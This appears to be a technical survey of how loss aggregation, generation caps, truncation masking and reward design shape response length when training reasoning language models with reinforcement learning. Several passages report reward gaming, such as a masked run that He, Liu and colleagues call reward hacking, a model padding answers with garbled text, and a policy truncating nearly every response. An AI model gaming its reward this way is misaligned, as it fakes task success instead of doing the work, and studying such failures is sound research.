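The checker scores each finished segment. An unfinished segment gets the highest score among its later continuations, so a sound first step keeps its credit even if one attempt to continue it fails. If the two segments in a pair have different scores, the higher-scoring one has an advantage of 1 and the other −1. Each new token then has weight $\pm1/(2L)$, where $L$ is the length of each segment, and text inherited from an earlier pair has no weight.

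Ding and colleagues compared EqLen with other methods, using equal computing time and five random seeds. On AIME25, Qwen3-32B reached 84.2% with EqLen, 78.8% with LUSPO, 78.2% with DAPO and 75.8% with GRPO. EqLen also produced about six times as many usable training samples per hour as GRPO.

Equal length seems to account for little of this gain. In one variant, generation ended as soon as the first answer stopped, so each run produced only one equal-length pair. This variant reached 77.5% accuracy, about the same as Dr. GRPO (77.4%). Most of the improvement came from the additional pairs, which supply more training data and give credit to intermediate steps.

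Even with segments of equal length, the method is not neutral about stopping. Only one segment in each pair contains a stop token. The unfinished one is continued several times and scores 1 if any of the continuations is right. Suppose that every finished answer has a 50% chance of being right, and that an unfinished segment leads to three independent attempts. The unfinished segment then scores 1 with probability 87.5%, so the update favours it in 43.75% of pairs and favours the finished one in only 6.25%, although stopping did not make an answer any less likely to be right. This should encourage longer answers. Scoring the unfinished segment by the average of its continuations would remove this advantage, but doing so lowered accuracy to 80.6%.

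### Two meanings of "unbiased"

Researchers use "unbiased" in two senses. Liu, Chen and colleagues mean that the average update follows the gradient of expected reward, and He, Luo and colleagues claim the same for VL Norm. Huang and colleagues use "bias" to mean unequal treatment of answers because of their length. A constant divisor is unbiased in the first sense but not the second. Per-response averaging gives every answer the same total weight, apart from its advantage, but its average update does not follow the gradient of expected reward.

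In July 2026, Ding and several of the same co-authors published *On the Impossibility of Unbiased and Length-Invariant Policy Optimization with Outcome Rewards*. Schwab describes it as a study of whether policy optimization can have a correct gradient and also be neutral about length, for different classes of policy. The result depends on explicit assumptions about what the policies in a class can represent (realizability).

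We can derive the conflict in a simple case. Suppose a policy can freely adjust the probability of each response, the reward depends only on whether the whole answer is right, and right answers can differ in length. Let the training rule multiply each response's summed loss by a factor $w(L)$ that depends only on the response's length $L$.

The true gradient gives two right answers the same weight $1-b$, where the baseline $b$ is below 1. To match its direction, the rule must also give them equal weights, so

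$$w(L_1)(1-b)=w(L_2)(1-b),$$

and therefore $w(L_1)=w(L_2)$. Since this holds for any two lengths that right answers can have, $w$ must be constant across them. But with a constant factor, an answer's total weight over its tokens grows in proportion to its length. Giving every answer the same total would require $w(L)$ to be proportional to $1/L$. Both conditions can hold only if all right answers have the same length.

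The argument depends on each of its assumptions. If the policy's parameters make the probabilities of two correct answers always change in the same proportion, unequal weights need not change the direction of the update. The argument also does not cover rewards for intermediate steps, because they allow different tokens in one response to have different weights.

A stronger kind of neutrality, in which training leaves average length unchanged, also conflicts with the true gradient. By the covariance rule, an update that follows the true gradient changes average length whenever right and wrong answers to a prompt differ in average length.

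### When dividing by length lowers the success rate

An update can differ from the true gradient and still raise the success rate. Schwab worked out when such an update fails to, using the three outcomes from the first section: a wrong answer of 100 tokens (probability 0.1), a right answer of 1 token (0.1) and a right answer of 100 tokens (0.8). The success rate is therefore 0.9. With that as the baseline, dividing by length gives the outcomes weights of $-0.9/100$, $0.1/1$ and $0.1/100$.

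The policy stores one adjustable number, called a logit, for each outcome, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The table compares a natural-gradient step, which the covariance rule assumes, with an ordinary gradient step on the logits, and gives changes per unit of step size.

| Outcome | Probability | Weight | Change, natural gradient | Change, ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
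| Wrong, 100 tokens | 0.1 | −0.009 | −0.00189 | +0.00031 |
| Right, 1 token | 0.1 | 0.100 | +0.00901 | +0.00140 |
| Right, 100 tokens | 0.8 | 0.001 | −0.00712 | −0.00171 |

The ordinary step makes the wrong answer more likely, whereas the natural-gradient step makes it less likely. Both favour the one-token answer, whose weight is 100 times that of the other right answer, but the ordinary step also moves the logits of common outcomes more than those of rare ones. It lowers the logit of the long right answer by 0.00712 and that of the wrong answer by 0.00189. The wrong answer gains probability because its logit falls by less than the probability-weighted average, which is 0.00498. Answers therefore become less accurate as well as shorter, with mean length falling by about 0.14 tokens per unit of step size. Without the division, the same kind of step would raise the success rate.

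The outcome depends on how much longer the long answers are. Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be the probabilities of the wrong answer, the short right answer and the long right answer, and let the long answers be $\kappa$ times the length of the short one. With $s=y^2+z^2$ and $D=s-y-x(1-x)$, a small step lowers the success rate exactly when $D$ is positive and

$$\kappa>1+\frac{s+(1-x)^2}{yD}.$$

Here $s=0.65$ and $D=0.46$, so the threshold is about 32.7, well below the actual ratio of 100. Schwab also checked 1,176 combinations of the three probabilities. None gave a harmful step when the long answers were up to 10 times as long as the short one, but 13% did when they were 100 times as long.

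The reversal does not occur just because wrong answers are longer than right ones. If all right answers share one factor and all wrong answers share another, the average update for a prompt points exactly along the true gradient, however the policy is parameterized. Balanced Aggregation meets this condition, at least for large groups. Per-response averaging meets it only if length does not vary within either set of answers. When length does vary, the step is still safe as long as the resulting error is smaller than the part of the update that follows the true gradient. The natural-gradient guarantee from the first section does not help here, because it requires a policy that can adjust every response freely.

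A weighting that lowers reward at first can still produce the better final policy. In a small simulated task, Schwab started from a policy with an average reward of 0.855 and used batches of 32 trajectories. After 512 trajectories, length-divided training had lowered the reward by 0.004, while undivided training had raised it by 0.021. After 8,192 trajectories, the length-divided policy had reached 0.971 and the undivided one 0.955. The length-divided policy also finished ahead at half and at double the step size. Schwab built the task to produce the initial decline, so the results don't show how often such a recovery happens in language models.

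### Choosing a rule for a given spread of lengths

If all answers to a prompt have similar lengths, every rule gives nearly the same direction for that prompt, and the choice matters little.

When right and wrong answers differ in length but lengths vary little within each set, Huang and colleagues recommend per-response averaging over token averaging because it keeps the two sets in balance. Balanced Aggregation is then almost identical to per-response averaging. Qwen3-1.7B was closest to this pattern, and per-response averaging gave it better final accuracy than token averaging on both training sets.

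Huang and colleagues recommend token averaging when lengths vary widely but right and wrong answers have similar average lengths, because dividing by each answer's own length gives long responses too little influence. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was closer to this pattern, and its peak accuracy was higher with token averaging on both sets. Across both models, the recommended rule was more accurate in six of eight comparisons of peak and final accuracy. On Countdown, by contrast, per-response averaging did better even though many answers were very long. Those long answers may have been mostly wrong, or their noise may have mattered more than the distortion from dividing by length.

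When lengths vary widely and right and wrong answers also differ in average length, Balanced Aggregation or a length-weighted baseline is the safer starting point, because both reduce noise without favouring the shortest right answers. If very long answers still make training unstable, VL Norm with $\alpha$ below 1 is worth trying, but it brings back some of that preference. The preference is most dangerous when a few right answers are many times shorter than the rest, which may happen on tasks where a model can guess.

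## Generation caps and truncation as a hidden length penalty

A response that reaches the generation cap usually ends before giving its final answer, so the longest responses to a prompt nearly all fail, even if a few hundred more tokens would have made them right. A truncated response also contains no stop token, so penalising it makes the model more likely to stop at every position in that response.

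### How the pressure depends on the share of truncated answers

Suppose the cap is 8,000 tokens and half of the answers that finish are right. The right ones average 4,500 tokens and the finished wrong ones 3,500, so training would lengthen answers if none were truncated. The table applies the covariance rule as the cap cuts off a growing share of answers, assuming an undivided loss and a large group. The last column shows how often a group of 16 would contain no right answer.

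| Answers truncated | Success rate | Covariance of length and advantage | Groups of 16 with no right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | +500 | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 45% | +90 | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 40% | −245 | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 30% | −720 | 0.3% |
| 60% | 20% | −950 | 3% |
| 80% | 10% | −900 | 19% |
| 95% | 2.5% | −528 | 67% |

Once more than 12.5% of answers reach the cap, training switches from lengthening answers to shortening them, even though longer answers are more often right among those that finish. This would be true even if every truncated answer would have been right with more room, because the calculation does not include that chance. The pressure to shorten is strongest when about two thirds of answers are truncated, then weakens because few right answers remain to compare with the failures.

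He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, write the expected reward on a prompt as a product:

$$\text{reward}=P(\text{finished})\times P(\text{right}\mid\text{finished}).$$

A policy can raise its overall accuracy by finishing more responses within the cap or by getting more of the finished ones right. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model was trained with a cap of about 8,000 tokens, which initially cut off roughly 40% of responses. Over the first 100 steps, overall accuracy rose because far fewer responses were truncated, while accuracy among finished responses fell sharply. Some of that fall may be because the responses that newly fit under the cap were probably for harder problems.

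A truncated response may already contain a correct solution. *FrogNano* (2026) gives a reward of 0.5 to a coding agent that has repaired the program but is cut off before it finishes, compared with 1 for a solution that finishes in time. In mathematics, the answer may appear long before the response ends. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a run whose format rule did not require the model to stop after answering. Length rose quickly while the reward stayed flat, because the model kept adding garbled text after the answer. A stricter format that required a stop token prevented this.

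### A gradual penalty near the cap

A plain cap treats an answer that finishes one token early like any other. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, add a penalty that grows over the last stretch before it. If $L_{\max}$ is the cap and $L_{\text{cache}}$ the width of that stretch, a response of length $L$ receives an extra

$$R_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}0, & L\le L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}\\[2pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}})-L}{L_{\text{cache}}}, & L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}<L\le L_{\max}\\[6pt] -1, & L>L_{\max}.\end{cases}$$

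The cap is 20,480 tokens, and the penalty grows over the last 4,096, starting at 16,384. The checker gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. With the penalty, a right answer of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5, a right answer that ends just before the cap scores about 0, and a truncated answer scores −2. The longest right answer therefore scores higher than a short wrong one. Unlike penalties that grow with length well below the cap, this one does not affect most answers.

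When they added the gradual penalty to a version of GRPO they had already modified, accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 38% to 41%. The gain may depend on those earlier changes. On the Countdown puzzles, He, Luo and colleagues found that the same penalty produced the shortest answers of the variants they compared and did not improve accuracy.

### Leaving truncated answers out of the loss

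Yu, Zhang and colleagues also tried ignoring truncated responses, arguing that sound reasoning should not lose reward just for being long. This masking raised plain GRPO's score on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. But it weakens or removes the pressure to finish. In one example, 40% of answers are truncated, half of the rest are right, and each answer's weight is its reward minus the baseline.

| Treatment of truncated answers | Baseline | Average weight, finished | Weight, truncated |
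|---|---|---|---|
| Score them zero | 0.3 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Drop from the loss, keep in the baseline | 0.3 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Drop from both | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The advantage of finishing falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and then to zero across the three treatments. He, Liu and colleagues tested all three, and truncation followed the same order, falling most when truncated answers scored zero and rising when they were excluded from both the loss and the baseline. In that last run, finished answers became more accurate while overall training accuracy declined, which He, Liu and colleagues regard as a form of reward hacking. With 32,000 tokens available at test time, the three models were equally accurate on AIME 2024, so masking used more tokens without improving accuracy.

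In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for PPO. If both the policy and an accurate value network learn only from finished responses, the update follows the gradient of $\mathbb{E}[R\mid\text{finished}]$, the average reward among responses that finish. This objective is higher for a policy that finishes 10% of its answers and gets 80% of those right than for one that finishes 90% and gets half of those right, although their overall success rates are 8% and 45%. The proof treats each response as a single action, so the result may not hold token by token. When they trained Qwen3.5-9B this way on open-ended programming problems, the share of truncated responses approached 100%.

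Training the value network, but not the policy, on truncated responses (the middle row of the table) gave higher rewards and less truncation. Reward still dropped suddenly near step 160, and a run with no masking collapsed repeatedly, so scoring every truncated answer as a failure can also be unstable.

*Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, a blog post by kalomaze, opposes masking altogether: "Masking does not induce pressure. It is the absence of pressure." One of kalomaze's complaints is that DAPO's version still counts the masked answers in the baseline. Counting them is inconsistent, but it is the only thing that keeps some pressure on the model to finish. The post also quotes documentation for the training library verl, according to which most DAPO experiments, including the best one, did not use masking.

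Masking seems most useful when a cap is too tight for the model. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that masking stabilised training and improved results with a cap of 8,000 tokens. With a cap of 32,000, training without masking gave shorter answers and better performance, particularly on code. Some developers, however, want to preserve long answers. According to the model card for *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, masking let the related DeepCoder model, trained with a 32,000-token cap, work with 64,000 tokens at test time.

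### Raising the cap in stages

Training with a short cap takes less compute, which is the usual reason for starting with one and raising it later. Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, with a cap of 8,000 tokens, then raised it to 16,000 at step 1,040 and 24,000 at step 1,520. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 28.8% before training and reached 33%, 38% and 43% over the three stages. Training took 3,800 GPU hours. Luo, Tan and colleagues estimate that copying DeepSeek-R1's procedure, with about 8,000 steps at 32,000 tokens or more, would have taken at least 70,000 GPU hours.

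Under such a schedule, length typically falls and then rises, and the change of cap is one cause of the reversal. In the Skywork project, the first stage cut the average answer length on AIME 2024 from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, at about the same accuracy. He, Liu and colleagues measured this with a 32,000-token limit, so the drop reflects a change in the model, not just truncation at the training cap. Length and accuracy then rose together in the later stages. When the cap rises, answers with lengths between the old and new caps no longer fail automatically, and some of them are correct.

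They also compared this approach with using the higher cap throughout. One 7-billion-parameter model trained with a 16,000-token cap from the start, and another with an 8,000-token cap until step 540 and a 16,000-token cap afterwards. Both reached about 60% on AIME 2024, and the staged run saved around 100 hours over 1,000 steps. The early shortening evidently did not destroy the model's ability to reason at length.

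The cap in the first stage can still be too low. *FastCuRL* (2025) found that entropy, the spread of the model's choices, fell quickly to a low value with caps of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 tokens, but stabilised with caps of 16,000 or more. In *Ring-Zero*, however, raising the cap from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled average length but increased reward only marginally.

### DLER: the cap as the only length penalty

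In *DLER* (2025), Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA deliberately use truncation to make reasoning models concise. A correct answer within 4,000 tokens earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. Earlier attempts of this kind had lost accuracy, which they blame on the training algorithm rather than the penalty. They trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on about 40,000 competition problems, sampling 16 answers per prompt.

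Their first diagnosis is that truncation makes rewards more variable within a group, and that GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation then gives biased advantages. DLER subtracts the group's mean reward but normalises across the whole batch:

$$A_i=R_i-\mathrm{mean}_{\text{group}}(R),\qquad A_i^{\text{norm}}=\frac{A_i-\mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)}.$$

The accompanying proof that bias grows with the variance is not convincing. Bias there means any difference between the standardised and the plain advantage. With 0-or-1 rewards, that difference shrinks as the variance grows, because the standard deviation is at most 0.5 and more variance brings it closer to 1, where dividing by it would change nothing.

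The benefit more likely comes from reducing the weight that GRPO gives to rare outcomes. If only one answer in 16 is right and fits under the cap, its advantage is 3.87, compared with 1 for each right answer in an evenly split group. Batch normalisation uses the same divisor for both groups, which reduces the ratio from 3.9 to 1.9. A tight cap produces many groups with a single success, and batch normalisation gives one lucky short answer less weight in those groups. In a comparison on the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling under GRPO. With batch normalisation, it began to recover after about 100 steps and was around 3 points higher than under GRPO at a similar length.

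Entropy still collapsed. Liu, Dong and colleagues traced this to clipping, which removed the gradient from about 1% of tokens. Many were low-probability words that open a new line of reasoning, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". Under the usual upper bound of 1.2, a token with probability 0.01 stops gaining at 0.012. Raising the bound to 1.28 let such tokens gain more, and entropy recovered after an initial drop.

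The remaining problem was a shortage of useful groups. Early on, nearly half of the prompts had no successful answer among 16, mostly because of truncation. Later, about 40% had only successes. Neither kind of group gives a direct signal, so DLER discards both and samples more prompts until the batch is full. Without this step, length settled near 2,000 tokens, half the cap. With it, length fell quickly and then rose towards 4,000. Part of that rise may reflect the harder prompts left in the recorded batches, but accuracy on AIME 2024 also recovered fully.

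The table compares each model before and after training. The third model, Nemotron, had a limit of 6,000 tokens.

| Model | Mean tokens | Mean accuracy, five benchmarks | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5B | 10,499 → 2,466 | 51.7% → 56.7% | 29.8% → 34.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7B | 7,747 → 2,405 | 68.0% → 69.7% | 55.4% → 55.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano, 8B | 5,996 → 2,735 | 73.4% → 73.4% | 66.4% → 63.5% |

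Response length fell by 77% and 69% in the two distilled models with no loss of average accuracy. On the hardest benchmark, however, Nemotron lost 3 points, which Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute to public training data that is too weak for the model. Scaling the largest quarter of the parameter changes by 0.7 and adding only those to the original model restored the accuracy at a length of 3,237 tokens. When Wu and colleagues retested the 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 50.6% on AIME 2024, below the 55.1% they measured for the original.

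The DLER model's shorter answers also solve fewer problems in the same number of attempts. With 16 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 83.3% at least once, and the DLER model 75.2%. The DLER model needed 256 attempts to match the original's 83.3%, but generated them in 85 seconds per problem, compared with 221 seconds for the original's 16. The extra attempts are worthwhile if the answers can be checked automatically.

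Liu, Dong and colleagues also tried more elaborate length penalties in their recipe. These traded length against accuracy differently, but none beat plain truncation on both. Plain truncation also needed the least compute for training, because generation stops at the limit. Halving the limit on prompts the model mostly solved shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's answers by another 10%, but its AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 55.6% to 53.9%.

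### Cutting off only unusually long right answers

Wu and colleagues aim their correction at easy problems, where answers grow through habits that the model learned on hard ones. GRPO has no way to restrain these habits when every answer is right. Their method, dynamic outlier truncation, adds one. For each group in which all answers are right, it computes the mean $\mu_L$ and standard deviation $\sigma_L$ of length and sets a limit

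$$T=\lfloor\mu_L+3\sigma_L\rfloor.$$

The method cuts any answer at least 32 tokens over the limit to $T$ tokens and scores it again. Suppose 31 answers have 1,000 tokens and one has 3,000. The limit, three standard deviations above the mean length, is 2,106 tokens, so the long answer loses its ending and, usually, its reward. If it is the only answer without a reward, GRPO gives it an advantage of −5.57 and each of the others +0.18. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which DLER removes, turns this one rare failure into a strong signal. This helps explain how a method that changes fewer than 0.5% of responses can have a visible effect. The method needs groups of more than ten answers, because in a smaller group no answer can be more than three standard deviations above the mean.

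Training also used an ordinary cap of 8,000 tokens. On AIME 2024 the results were as follows.

| Model | Mean tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5B | 15,498 → 5,151 | 30.0% → 52.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7B | 13,088 → 4,903 | 55.1% → 62.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 32B | 10,299 → 4,151 | 72.4% → 73.2% |

The outlier rule accounts for about a sixth of this shortening. Without it, the rest of the recipe reduced the smallest model's answers to 6,879 tokens, with 51.5% accuracy. The ordinary cap is a likely cause of much of the remaining reduction. Adding the rule to the recipe shortened answers by 35% on AMC, an easier competition, compared with 25% on AIME 2024, which fits the rule's focus on problems the model already solves.

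Exempting the hard problems from the limit also mattered. When Wu and colleagues applied it to every group, the smallest model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 47.8%, and the model still used almost as many tokens. Limits of one or two standard deviations made training collapse. Lowering the ordinary cap to 4,000 tokens shortened the largest model's answers to 2,622 tokens, but its accuracy dropped to 65.3%, seven points below its starting accuracy.

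## Why average length rises and falls within one training run

Many people expect answers to grow steadily during reinforcement learning because DeepSeek-R1-Zero's did. DeepSeek trained this model by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked examples, and published a curve of its response length. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's description of the curve as "a steady increase in thinking time", driven by "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". DeepSeek's researchers concluded that the model was learning to refine its reasoning over hundreds to thousands of tokens. They thought the extra length also led to new habits, such as reflecting on earlier steps and exploring alternative solutions.

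A single rising curve is not enough to tell this explanation from others. Right answers may have been longer than wrong ones for some unrelated reason, and Liu, Chen and colleagues found that the loss formula can lengthen answers without making the model more accurate. Other training runs with automatic checkers have produced curves with quite different shapes.

### Curves with turning points

In *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization*, Fan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Response length rose, dipped, recovered and then levelled off, ending higher than under ordinary PPO. Their method generates up to 8,000 tokens of each answer per training step and continues unfinished answers in later steps, up to 24,000 tokens in total. An answer that reaches 8,000 tokens does not count as a failure, so that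 limit probably did not cause the dip. The researchers suggest that the model was refining how it reasoned, but they did not test this.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GeometryZero*, trained Qwen2.5 models on geometry problems with the diagrams written out as text. Their method also rewards length, so their comparison runs with plain GRPO, which rewarded only right answers and the required format, are more informative here. In the 7-billion-parameter model, length rose quickly over the first few steps, fell and then rose again. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, length rose and fell but did not rise again.

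They hypothesize that the model first learns from the format reward to write out its reasoning before the answer, then cuts redundant text as it becomes more accurate, and later learns more complex reasoning. They suggest that the smaller model lacks the capacity for this last stage. Its answers did lengthen again under their own method, but the length bonus could have caused that without any improvement in reasoning.

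In *STAR-R1* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was trained to work out which objects had changed, and how, between two images. It earned 5 points for each fully correct change and 1.5 or 0.5 for a partly correct one, and lost points for wrong or missing changes. Response length fell quickly, climbed slowly and then stabilised. Li and colleagues read sample answers from different stages of training. The model first replaced wordy descriptions of several objects with short statements about single ones, and later began to compare all the objects in both images. These samples give some support to Li and colleagues' explanation of the changes in length, but the researchers counted full comparisons only in the finished model. It made full comparisons in 67% of cases where the viewpoint stayed the same and 81% where it changed.

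Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B with GRPO on short Python problems, and median answer length fell in both models. They capped answers at 4,096 tokens. The reward was the share of unit tests that the program passed, or −0.25 if the answer contained no code block. Median length followed a similar path when they corrupted the reward by reversing all the test results for a random 10% of groups.

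The covariance rule helps explain why the noise made so little difference. Reversing every result in a group turns each reward $r$ into $1-r$, which changes the sign of every advantage. With 10% of groups reversed, the advantages are on average $0.9-0.1=0.8$ times their clean values, and so is their covariance with length. The noise should therefore slightly slow any change in length without altering its direction.

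The penalty for missing code is even less sensitive to the noise, because Plesner and colleagues left it in place when they reversed the test results. Suppose half the answers in a group are cut off at the cap before any code appears, while the other half finish in 2,000 tokens and pass every test. The finished answers score 1 and the others −0.25, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. Reversing the test results lowers the finished answers' score to 0, which is still above −0.25, so the advantages remain +1 and −1 and the pressure towards shorter answers is as strong as before.

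Plesner and colleagues noticed that many early answers were repetitive and hit the token limit, and they suggest that shorter answers helped the models finish. They did not measure how often answers hit the limit, so this too is conjecture. These two models already reasoned at length before reinforcement learning, which may also explain some of the contrast with DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

The table compares the length curves with each model's performance before and after training. The geometry scores are the best of three attempts, averaged over four benchmarks. The image scores are the share of test cases with every change correct, and the Python scores are the average reward.

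| Model and task | Length during training | Performance before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, geometry, GRPO | rise, fall, rise | 48.3% → 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, geometry, GRPO | rise, fall | 26.8% → 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, changes between images | fast fall, slow rise | 3.8% → 61.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, Python | fall | 0.49 → 0.88 |
| GLM4 9B, Python | fall | 0.61 → 0.88 |

Every model improved, so steady growth in length is not necessary for learning. The smaller geometry model gained 6.1 points without the final rise in length, not much less than the 7.3 points the larger one gained with it. However, some of the improvement in Python may have come from finishing more answers within the cap rather than writing better programs.

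### How one reward can change direction

Mean length can follow any of these shapes without any change in the reward. With a right-or-wrong reward and no length weighting in the loss, the covariance rule gives each problem a covariance of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(\bar L_{\text{right}}-\bar L_{\text{wrong}})$. Mean length therefore switches between rising and falling if the length gap between right and wrong answers changes sign, or if problems with the opposite gap come to dominate the update.

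Suppose a policy trains on equal numbers of easy and hard problems.

| Stage | Easy problems | Hard problems | Average covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% right; right answers 300 tokens, wrong 500: −100 | 1% right; right answers 900 tokens, wrong 500: +40 | −30 |
| Middle | all right: 0 | 10% right; right answers 900 tokens, wrong 500: +120 | +60 |
| Late | all right: 0 | 90% right; right answers 900 tokens, wrong 2,000: −330 | −165 |

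At first, most of the training signal comes from easy problems. Their correct answers are short and direct, so mean length falls. Once the policy solves these problems every time, all their answers get the same reward and they no longer provide a signal. Most of the signal then comes from hard problems. Most attempts at these are quick guesses, and the few successes come from longer working, so mean length rises. Late in training, the policy has mostly stopped guessing and its remaining failures are long, unsuccessful searches, so mean length falls again.

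Only the sign of each change matters in this example, because the size depends on the step size and on how training on one problem affects the others. The rule alone does not explain why wrong answers to the hard problems grow from 500 to 2,000 tokens, because it makes all wrong answers to a problem less likely in the same proportion. The growth may occur because a policy that has learned to work through hard problems also works longer on those it fails, and GRPO's division by response length can add to the effect.

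Average length can plateau because few problems still give a training signal, or because some problems push length up about as strongly as others push it down. In the second case, changing the mix of training problems could make average length rise or fall again.

None of these papers reports how the gap between right and wrong answers changes during training, so we cannot tell whether this happened in any of their runs. *SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect support. It compares two runs that trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Answers started to lengthen about 150 steps earlier in the run that learned faster. This would make sense if growth begins once the model has mastered the easier puzzles, rather than after a fixed number of updates. But these are only two runs, and they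 also differed in how they grouped answers into batches.

Problems that a model always solves can still affect length if the reward has a length term. In *Residual Advantage* (Chen and Pang, 2026), a correct answer to a mathematics problem gets the full reward up to 8,000 tokens, with the reward then falling steadily to zero at the 12,000-token cap. If all eight answers in a group are correct and under 8,000 tokens, every advantage is zero. But if one of them has 10,000 tokens, its reward is only 0.5, which gives it an advantage of about −2.5 and the other seven about +0.35. As the model improves, more groups consist entirely of correct answers, and these groups can only train the model towards shorter answers.

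### Learning the format first

Format is usually easier to learn than the task, so it can dominate the first few updates. In the logic puzzle experiment, the validation score jumped over the first 25 steps as the model learned to follow the required format, while mean length dropped to its minimum. Wang, Wang and colleagues also attribute the early rise in length in their geometry models to format learning.

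Both explanations could be right, because whether length rises or falls depends on how the answers break the format. If a model tends to answer straight away, the format requires it to add a block of reasoning, which lengthens its answers. If it tends to ramble and never reaches the marked answer, its shorter answers will be the ones that comply. The pressure from the format is temporary, and other forces may later move length in the opposite direction.

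Learning the format cannot explain every early change in length. Li and colleagues found that their vision-language model's answers shortened quickly even though it followed the format almost from the start.

### The mix of right and wrong answers

Average length can fall even while both right and wrong answers are getting longer. On a single problem, it is

$$\bar L=p\,\bar L_{\text{right}}+(1-p)\,\bar L_{\text{wrong}}.$$

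Between two points in training, it therefore changes by

$$\Delta\bar L=\Delta p\,\big(L^*_{\text{right}}-L^*_{\text{wrong}}\big)+p^*\,\Delta\bar L_{\text{right}}+(1-p^*)\,\Delta\bar L_{\text{wrong}},$$

where a star marks the average of a quantity's values at the two points. The first term is the effect of getting more answers right, and the other two come from changes in the length of right and wrong answers.

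Suppose the success rate rises from 20% to 80%, while right answers grow from 600 to 700 tokens and wrong ones from 2,000 to 2,400. Mean length falls from 1,720 to 1,040 tokens. The change in success rate contributes $0.6\times(650-2{,}200)=-930$ tokens, and the growth in right and wrong answers contributes $0.5\times100+0.5\times400=250$. Both kinds of answer became longer, but someone who saw only the average would conclude that the model had learned to be brief.

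Under the idealised update behind the covariance rule, the first term accounts for the whole change. If right answers to the same problem become longer or shorter, the cause may instead be a loss that weights answers by length, other terms in the reward, or a tendency the model learned on other problems.

This calculation works for one problem at a time, because pooled averages also shift when the model starts to solve harder problems.

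### Batch order and very long answers

Average length can rise or fall during a run without any change in the policy. Zhang and colleagues designed SortedRL to save the time computers spend waiting for the longest answers in a batch. The system starts more answers than one update needs and trains on those that finish first. It puts the interrupted prompts back in the queue and takes no new ones until it has used every prompt in the current group. Short answers therefore go into the early updates and long ones into the last, a pattern Zhang and colleagues call short-short-long.

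For example, a group might supply four batches with mean lengths of 400, 700, 1,200 and 3,700 tokens. Even if the policy never changed, the curve would climb from 400 to 3,700 and drop back every four updates. Averaging over the whole group gives 1,500 tokens and removes this pattern.

A second distortion remains because, in one version of the method, an interrupted prompt starts again from the beginning, and a long answer may be replaced by a shorter one on the next attempt. Which answers are used for training can also affect what the model learns. When Zhang and colleagues dropped the rule about using up each group, so that the system kept taking whichever answers finished first, the training data skewed towards short answers and performance on the logic puzzles soon stopped improving.

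A few very long answers can also make the mean unreliable. In a batch of 512 answers from a reasoning model, Zhang and colleagues found that 80% ended within 3,000 tokens, while about 5% could run to the limit. If 95% of answers take 1,000 tokens and 5% run to a cap of 16,000, the mean is 1,750 tokens and the standard deviation of individual answers is about 3,270. For a batch of 512 independent answers, the standard error of the mean is then about 145 tokens, or 8%.

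Answers to the same problem tend to have similar lengths, which makes the batch average noisier. If the batch contains 16 answers to each of 32 problems, and the long answers all come from a few of those problems, the standard error is closer to 580 tokens, a third of the mean. Average length could then move by several hundred tokens between updates with no change in the policy.

The long answers can also make the mean a poor guide to the typical answer's length. If their share falls from 5% to 2%, the mean drops by 26%, to 1,300 tokens, while the median stays at 1,000. The mean and median can even move in opposite directions, as they did when Yin and colleagues trained a base model on chat prompts. The falling medians in the Python experiment are therefore better evidence than falling means would have been that typical answers became shorter.

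### Reading a length curve

Average length indicates how much compute it takes to generate the answers, and it can give early warning that training is failing. In one version of SortedRL, a newer policy completes interrupted answers that an older one began. When Zhang and colleagues used this version on the logic puzzles, length rose sharply, and performance then declined and never recovered. A sudden fall to a few tokens is also a warning, because the model may have stopped reasoning and started guessing.

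Length alone is not enough to tell whether reasoning has improved or the model is exploiting a flaw in the reward. Fan and colleagues treat length as an indicator of a model's capability, but in the mathematics runs of Zhang and colleagues, accuracy tended to improve while length was falling. Three further measurements make the length curve easier to interpret.

The most informative quantity to track is the length of right and wrong answers to the same problem. Repeating the covariance measurement throughout training, not just before it, would show whether the pressure on length changes sign near a turning point in average length.

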